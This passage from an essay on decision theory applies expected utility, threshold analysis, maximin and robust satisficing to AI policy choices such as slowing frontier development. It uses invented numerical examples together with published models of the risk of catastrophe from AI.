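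| Difficulty | Releasing a tested model | Requiring annual audits | Slowing frontier development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many plans | Slight: release, delay or limit access | Slight: the legislature can revise the rules | Severe: rivals respond in many ways |
| Missing possibilities | Uses that testers haven't imagined | Faults that auditors don't look for | Surprises from slowing and from not slowing |
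| No grounds for a prior | Partial grounds from tests | Few at first, more as audits accumulate | Almost none for the largest effects |
| Prizes that depend on the event | Slight | Slight | Severe only for someone who infers beliefs from bets or prices |

The first column describes a small world in which the worst outcome is a serious but limited incident. If OpenAI also considers the possibility that this model will permanently escape human control, its test results provide little evidence of how likely that is, and the release decision lacks grounds just as the decision to slow development does. The sorting therefore depends on how much of the grand world the decision-maker considers.

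### Climate, war and careers

A defender of expected utility can object that if a remote possibility is enough to rule out using the theory for a decision, the theory will apply to few decisions. It wouldn't apply to the decision about Iceland's hydropower plant, a government's choice between war and peace, or Savage's picnic. It also wouldn't apply to a student's choice between medicine and law, because she can't list all the lives she might lead, and the value of a high salary will depend on her health and on whom she comes to love.

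Given this objection, the restriction does not single out AI. If it applies to every decision with grand-world uncertainties, it excludes nearly every decision, and people who still use expected utility for climate policy have no special reason to give it up for AI. If people may instead reduce large problems to small worlds, as Savage advised, they may do so for AI too.

Carpenter and colleagues offer the best case for a real difference. In medicine and climate science, they argue, people generally know which harms to look for and have models of their frequency and severity. But they also say that medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary, tests and reporting systems that make the harms of drugs countable. If so, AI differs from medicine mainly in being new. They count the opioid epidemic among the risks that people can measure and model, though much of that measurement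 came after the epidemic had begun. Narayanan and Kapoor call the missing reference class "a matter of degree, not kind", and *Big Bang, Low Bar* also finds only a difference of degree between the evidence on AI and that on *Challenger*.

So the objection succeeds against anyone who says that AI as such lies outside Savage's theory. But differences of degree can still matter to a decision. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that a car insurer's estimates might vary by 20% depending on which past accidents it uses, which is good enough for setting premiums. Estimates of the probability of extinction in the 2022 tournament varied by a factor of at least 100. Suppose slowing AI would lower utility by 1 and halve the probability of a catastrophe worth −100. Slowing AI is then worth doing only if the initial probability of catastrophe is above 2%. It would be worth doing on the median AI expert's estimate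 of 3%, but not on the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38%.

Judged this way, a general slowdown of AI resembles an attack on a country that may be building nuclear weapons, since in both cases experts' estimates fall on both sides of the point where the choice changes. Releasing a tested model is more like approving a drug. The student choosing a career has better evidence than a government deciding on a slowdown or an attack, because many people have become doctors and lawyers before her, and she can usually change her decision later.

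It also commits people to treating similar cases alike. Someone who rejects an ungrounded 10% probability as a reason to slow AI should be just as ready to reject one as a reason for war, and Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler accept that consequence. The same standard applies to a government that speeds up AI development because someone has told it the chance of disaster is one in a million.

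## How AI policy analyses choose without an agreed probability

A government can't wait for experts to agree when their probability estimates fall on both sides of the point where its best choice changes. Some analysts still use expected utility and ask how high the probability would have to be to change the decision. Others use a rule that doesn't require settling on one probability. An invented example shows how these methods differ.

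A government must decide whether to let developers proceed with a powerful new AI system. Proceeding is worth 100 utiles if all goes well and −1,000 in a catastrophe, while delay is worth 60 for certain. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the expected utility of proceeding is

100 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p = 100 − 1,100p.

This is higher than 60 only if p is below 40/1,100, or about 3.6%.

### A threshold instead of a probability

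Like the developer deciding whether to release a model, the government doesn't need to know p if every serious estimate falls on the same side of the threshold. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommends this method, called threshold or break-even analysis, to regulators who know the range of possible benefits but not their probabilities. In one of his examples, a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, so it is worth adopting wherever in that range they fall.

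The method doesn't decide the choice when the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, as the AI experts' forecasts of extinction in the 2022 tournament would. The threshold also depends on the utilities. If the catastrophe has a utility of −10,000 instead of −1,000, the threshold falls to about 0.4%, so two people who agree on p may still disagree about whether to proceed.

### Expected welfare with the probability left open

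Growiec and Prettner carried out this kind of analysis for transformative AI. They start with four questions. Will such AI arrive within a given period? Will it take over the most important decisions? Will its goals conflict with human flourishing? If they don't at first, will it fail to correct them when circumstances change? Write p₁ to p₄ for the probabilities of answering yes, each given the earlier answers on that path. Then

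p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If the first two are 0.5 each, the third is 0.2 and the fourth is 0.1, the total is 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07, or 7%. Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk a benevolent planner would accept, without committing to any such figures.

In their model, consumption grows by 1.75% a year if AI doesn't take over. If it does, growth rises to between 5% and 40% a year for as long as humanity survives. The planner adds up the utility of all future years, gives later years less weight, and counts extinction as zero. The utility of consuming C times the subsistence minimum is

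u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ),

where θ measures aversion to risk. As θ approaches 1, this becomes the logarithm of C, which has no upper limit. With θ = 2 it is 1 − 1/C, which stays below 1 however rich people become. The results below assume growth of 30% a year after a takeover and a discount rate of 3%.

| What the planner would accept | Logarithmic utility | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction at the moment of takeover | up to about 45% | up to about 0.001% |
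| Certain extinction at a later date | after 42 years or more | after 379 years or more |
| A risk that keeps growing with consumption | only if it grows very slowly | never |

Growiec and Prettner didn't need to settle p, but their answer depends on θ. If θ = 2, which they consider realistic, even the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% is more than 300 times the highest p at which the planner would go ahead. With logarithmic utility, the planner would stop the project only under the most pessimistic forecasts.

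The limit of one in 100,000 also depends on how far above subsistence people already are. Growiec and Prettner's tables imply that consumption starts at about 47,000 times the subsistence level. With θ = 2, people at that level already have 99.998% of the utility that consumption could ever give them, so growth can add almost nothing. If they start at 50 times subsistence, which seems more plausible, the same formulas give a limit of about 1.1%, nearly a thousand times higher.

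The case for spending on safety depends less on these assumptions. Even with logarithmic utility, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Removing a 1% chance is worth about 19% of consumption a year, and removing a 0.1% chance about 2%. If consumption starts at 50 times the minimum, the 87.5% falls only to 75%. Growiec and Prettner compare these figures with an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, and conclude that it is investing far too little.

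That conclusion is incomplete because the planner pays to remove the risk entirely, and the model doesn't estimate how much risk a given amount of research would remove. A low probability can justify a large budget only if the money has a reasonable chance of reducing that probability.

### Leigh's defence of cost-benefit analysis

In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, Andrew Leigh adds a survival term to the usual welfare calculation, equal to 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards. A depression or a war lowers consumption for a time, but extinction sets the value of every later year to zero. He keeps cost-benefit analysis despite Knightian uncertainty because without it economists would have no disciplined way to account for the size of the loss.

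The calculation Leigh relies on starts with what people pay to avoid small risks to their own lives. Suppose someone would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. At the same rate, avoiding a 1% chance of extinction is worth $10,000 to that person, even without counting future generations. Leigh cites the economist Charles Jones, who applies this method to AI. In some versions of Jones's model, spending 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified even if future generations count for nothing. In his main version on that assumption, the justified spending is above 8%. For comparison, Jones puts the cost of limiting deaths during the COVID pandemic at around 4% of GDP.

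This doesn't require an exact p, since quite modest probabilities are enough to justify the spending. But it assumes that the value of avoiding everyone's death is the value people place on avoiding their own, multiplied by the population. Growiec and Prettner point out that humanity's willingness to risk extinction may differ from an individual's willingness to risk death. They cite an argument from evolutionary theory that people should be more averse to risks that strike everyone at once.

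Leigh also argues that dangers nobody has imagined are a reason to give more weight to prevention, because after extinction there is no chance to learn from the mistake. This argument supports his case for research, testing and monitoring better than it supports a general delay. If the unforeseen effects of AI turn out to be good, an extra safety test is unlikely to leave a country much worse off, but a long delay could.

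### When the worst case should decide

Sunstein distinguishes Knightian uncertainty, where people know the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, from ignorance, where they don't know the outcomes either. He also distinguishes pure Knightian uncertainty from bounded uncertainty, where people can place a probability within a range, such as 1% to 20%.

Which rule the government should use depends partly on whether its uncertainty is bounded or pure. If p could be anywhere from 1% to 20%, the expected utility of proceeding ranges from 89 down to −120, so maxmin expected utility favours delay. The older maximin rule uses no probabilities and compares only the worst outcomes, −1,000 for proceeding and 60 for delay, so it also favours delay.

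If success were worth 5,000 utiles instead of 100, the lowest expected utility of proceeding would rise to 3,800, and maxmin expected utility would favour proceeding. Maximin would still favour delay, because the worst outcome would be the same.

Sunstein takes his conditions for using maximin from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought the rule plausible when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they could gain above the guaranteed minimum, and face outcomes they could hardly accept. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner based a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions. Sunstein objects that the second condition makes the rule almost trivial, since nobody disputes that it is sensible to avoid a catastrophe when doing so sacrifices almost nothing, but real precautions are usually expensive.

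He would therefore allow maximin more readily when the worst case under one option is much worse than under the other, the options don't differ enormously in their potential gains, and following the rule doesn't cause very large losses. The original example is a good candidate for maximin because the worst outcomes differ by 1,060 utiles and the best by only 40, but it would be a poor candidate if success were worth 5,000 utiles.

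Sunstein's main argument against using maximin more widely is that eliminating the worst cases for AI would also eliminate large gains in health and income. A society that tried to eliminate every catastrophe of unknown probability might also have no resources left to prevent serious harms that are 90% likely. He adds that advocates of maximin once applied it to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, examples he thinks now look badly out of date.

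Sunstein rejects the common objection that maximin makes sense only for someone infinitely averse to risk. Under pure Knightian uncertainty, the chooser has no probabilities to use in judging whether she is being too cautious. Economists such as Milton Friedman have argued that her choices reveal probabilities anyway. Sunstein answers that his two Labradors' choices also reveal probabilities, but this doesn't show that the dogs have any objective basis for those probabilities.

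He thinks pure uncertainty is rare in regulation but does occur. He doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10% or 60%. He considers strong protective measures reasonable when a catastrophe is a genuine possibility and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

Gardiner adds that the threat has to be realistic. Otherwise, anyone could block a project by inventing a bad enough outcome. But someone who can say which threats are realistic already knows something about their probability. Maximin is therefore easiest to defend when people know enough to rule out fanciful outcomes but too little to put useful bounds on the probability of the rest.

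### Good enough in most scenarios

Many analysts of long-term policy want a rule that depends less on the worst case. In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) recommend robust satisficing, which means deciding what outcome would be good enough and then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest range of circumstances.

A well-known method of this kind is robust decision-making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. In one study, David Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, and both together. They used a computer search to choose 1,611 sets of assumptions about the economy and the climate, and measured how far each policy fell short of the best one. The tax and subsidies together could do better than the tax alone when consumers had different preferences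 and either learned from using new technologies or could expect them to get cheaper as more people adopted them. Analysts using this method then look for futures in which the favoured policy does badly, and can use those futures to design better policies.

Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, examined robust satisficing as a rule for choosing between policies. They agree that it addresses a weakness in maxmin expected utility, under which the most pessimistic prior determines the choice even when all the others favour a different option. In the version they discuss most, an option's score is the share of admissible priors under which its expected utility is good enough. The table applies this rule and several others to the original example, with priors spread evenly between 1% and 20%.

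| Rule | Proceed | Delay | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility at p = 1% | 89 | 60 | proceed |
| Expected utility at p = 10% | −10 | 60 | delay |
| Lowest expected utility | −120 | 60 | delay |
| Largest shortfall from the better option | 180 | 29 | delay |
| Share of priors giving at least 0 | 43% | 100% | delay |
| Share of priors giving at least 70 | 9% | 0% | proceed |

The last two rows both apply robust satisficing. If the government's standard is only 0 utiles, delay meets it under every prior. If the standard is 70, delay meets it under none, and the rule selects proceeding, even though proceeding reaches 70 under fewer than a tenth of the priors. The decision-maker sets the standard, so her choice of standard can determine the result as easily as a choice of prior can.

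Mogensen and Thorstad raise the further difficulty that counting priors looks very like assigning probabilities to them. Someone who gives each value of p from 1% to 20% equal weight, and treats the weights as probabilities, has an average p of 10.5% and can maximise expected utility with that figure. Savage had made the same point about people who are unsure of their probabilities. The government can also choose different weights. If it gives each doubling of p equal weight, the share of priors under which proceeding is worth at least 0 rises from 43% to 74%.

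Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a partial reply. Weights are probabilities only if exactly one of the priors is correct. Some philosophers think evidence can be so vague that the right response is the whole set of priors, none of which is the true one. The weights then measure only how much of the set supports an option. But researchers in this field often describe probabilities as unknown, which suggests there are correct ones to find. The reply also fails when analysts count possible futures instead of priors, as they usually do, because exactly one of those futures will happen.

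A defender could answer that robust satisficing was meant only to stop people from basing a large decision on a speculative estimate, not to avoid probabilities. That aim is reasonable, but it makes the method more a practical safeguard than a rival theory of rational choice.

One reason to require only that an option be good enough is that counting the priors under which each option is best can penalise options for being similar. Delay is best under 86% of the evenly spread priors and proceeding under 14%. But if the government considers seven slightly different lengths of delay, and the 86% is split equally among them, each is best under only about 12%, and proceeding wins. Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to an election in which similar candidates split the vote. Adding similar candidates does no harm if voters can approve of every candidate they find acceptable, and robust satisficing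 with a fixed standard avoids the problem in the same way.

This works only if the standard for what is good enough doesn't depend on which options are available. Lempert and colleagues usually measure how far an option falls short of the best one available, so adding an option can change which of the others are good enough. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer an absolute standard, especially for catastrophes, since the end of life on Earth would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it. They admit that other voting methods might do better still without any standard of what is good enough, and they consider this the greatest obstacle to justifying robust satisficing.

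### An outcome missing from the list

All these rules use the same list of outcomes. Suppose the government now assigns a probability of 0.1 to a catch-all state, which covers any outcome nobody has listed. In that state, proceeding could be anywhere from 500 utiles worse than delay to 500 better. Suppose also that the probability of the catastrophe is 1% if a listed outcome occurs, which gives proceeding an expected advantage of 29 utiles in that case. The listed outcomes then contribute 0.9 × 29 ≈ 26 utiles to the overall expected advantage of proceeding. The catch-all state can add or subtract up to 0.1 × 500 = 50, so the total lies between −24 and 76.

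A better estimate of p may not settle the choice. Even if p were zero, proceeding would be only 36 utiles better on the listed outcomes, less than the 50 that the unlisted outcome might subtract. But if p were above about 8.7%, delay would be better throughout the range. A threshold analysis can give an answer here only because the example limits the unlisted outcome's effect.

Rules for unknown probabilities need that limit too, because they can replace a missing probability but can't supply a missing outcome or its value. With p between 1% and 20%, maxmin expected utility still favours delay, unless the worst unlisted result of delay is more than 1,620 utiles below the worst unlisted result of proceeding. The limit of 500 rules that out. Without a limit, there is no lowest expected utility for maxmin to compare, and robust satisficing can't be used to judge whether the unlisted outcome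 is good enough.

### Whether ignorance favours caution

Good reason to think its list is incomplete may not be enough to justify the government delaying. In *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, Grant and Quiggin (2013) interpret the precautionary principle as a rule of thumb for people with limited reasoning ability who may face unfavourable surprises. The rule makes sense if similar past projects have mostly brought bad surprises and leaving things alone has brought few.

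The example shows that an unlisted outcome doesn't in general give a reason to prefer delay, because it can favour either option by the same amount. When p is high, delay can win throughout the range because of the listed catastrophe. If success were worth 200 utiles instead of 100 and p were 1%, proceeding would be ahead by 115 utiles on the listed outcomes and would win whatever the unlisted outcome was.

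Delaying AI could also have unforeseen results. A less careful rival might build the system first, or the delay might hold up a treatment for a disease that hasn't appeared yet. Growiec and Prettner discuss a version of this problem in which the possible effects can be listed. Transformative AI might reduce other extinction risks by designing vaccines or increase them by designing pathogens, and they say the overall effect is unclear. They think this effect matters little because they expect the risk from badly designed AI to be several orders of magnitude larger. This is a reason for caution based on a judgement about known dangers, not unforeseen ones.

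Mogensen and Thorstad mention another argument that might favour robust options, though they aren't sure whether to endorse it. A policy that does acceptably in every scenario people have thought of may be more likely to avoid disaster in the ones they haven't. This seems sensible when the unforeseen scenarios resemble the foreseen ones, as one year's floods resemble another's, but there is less reason to expect that resemblance with a new technology.

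A stronger reason for caution is that a government can usually end a delay but can't undo an extinction. Ending a delay doesn't always restore the earlier position, though, because a rival may have taken the lead or people whom the technology would have saved may have died. Caution has an advantage to the extent that waiting preserves the government's choices and gives it time to learn, which the government has to judge case by case.

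The government may also have more than two options. Grant and Quiggin consider it too strong to insist on the status quo whenever a project might bring unfavourable surprises. Sometimes a pilot project can reveal the hazards without exposing people to large losses. Suppose a limited trial of the AI system is better than delay by 10 utiles on average in the listed outcomes, and at most 50 utiles better or worse in the unlisted one. Its expected advantage is then 9 utiles plus or minus 5, so the trial is the better choice whatever the surprise turns out to be. The government would have to establish that the trial would contain the system before relying on the figure of 50.
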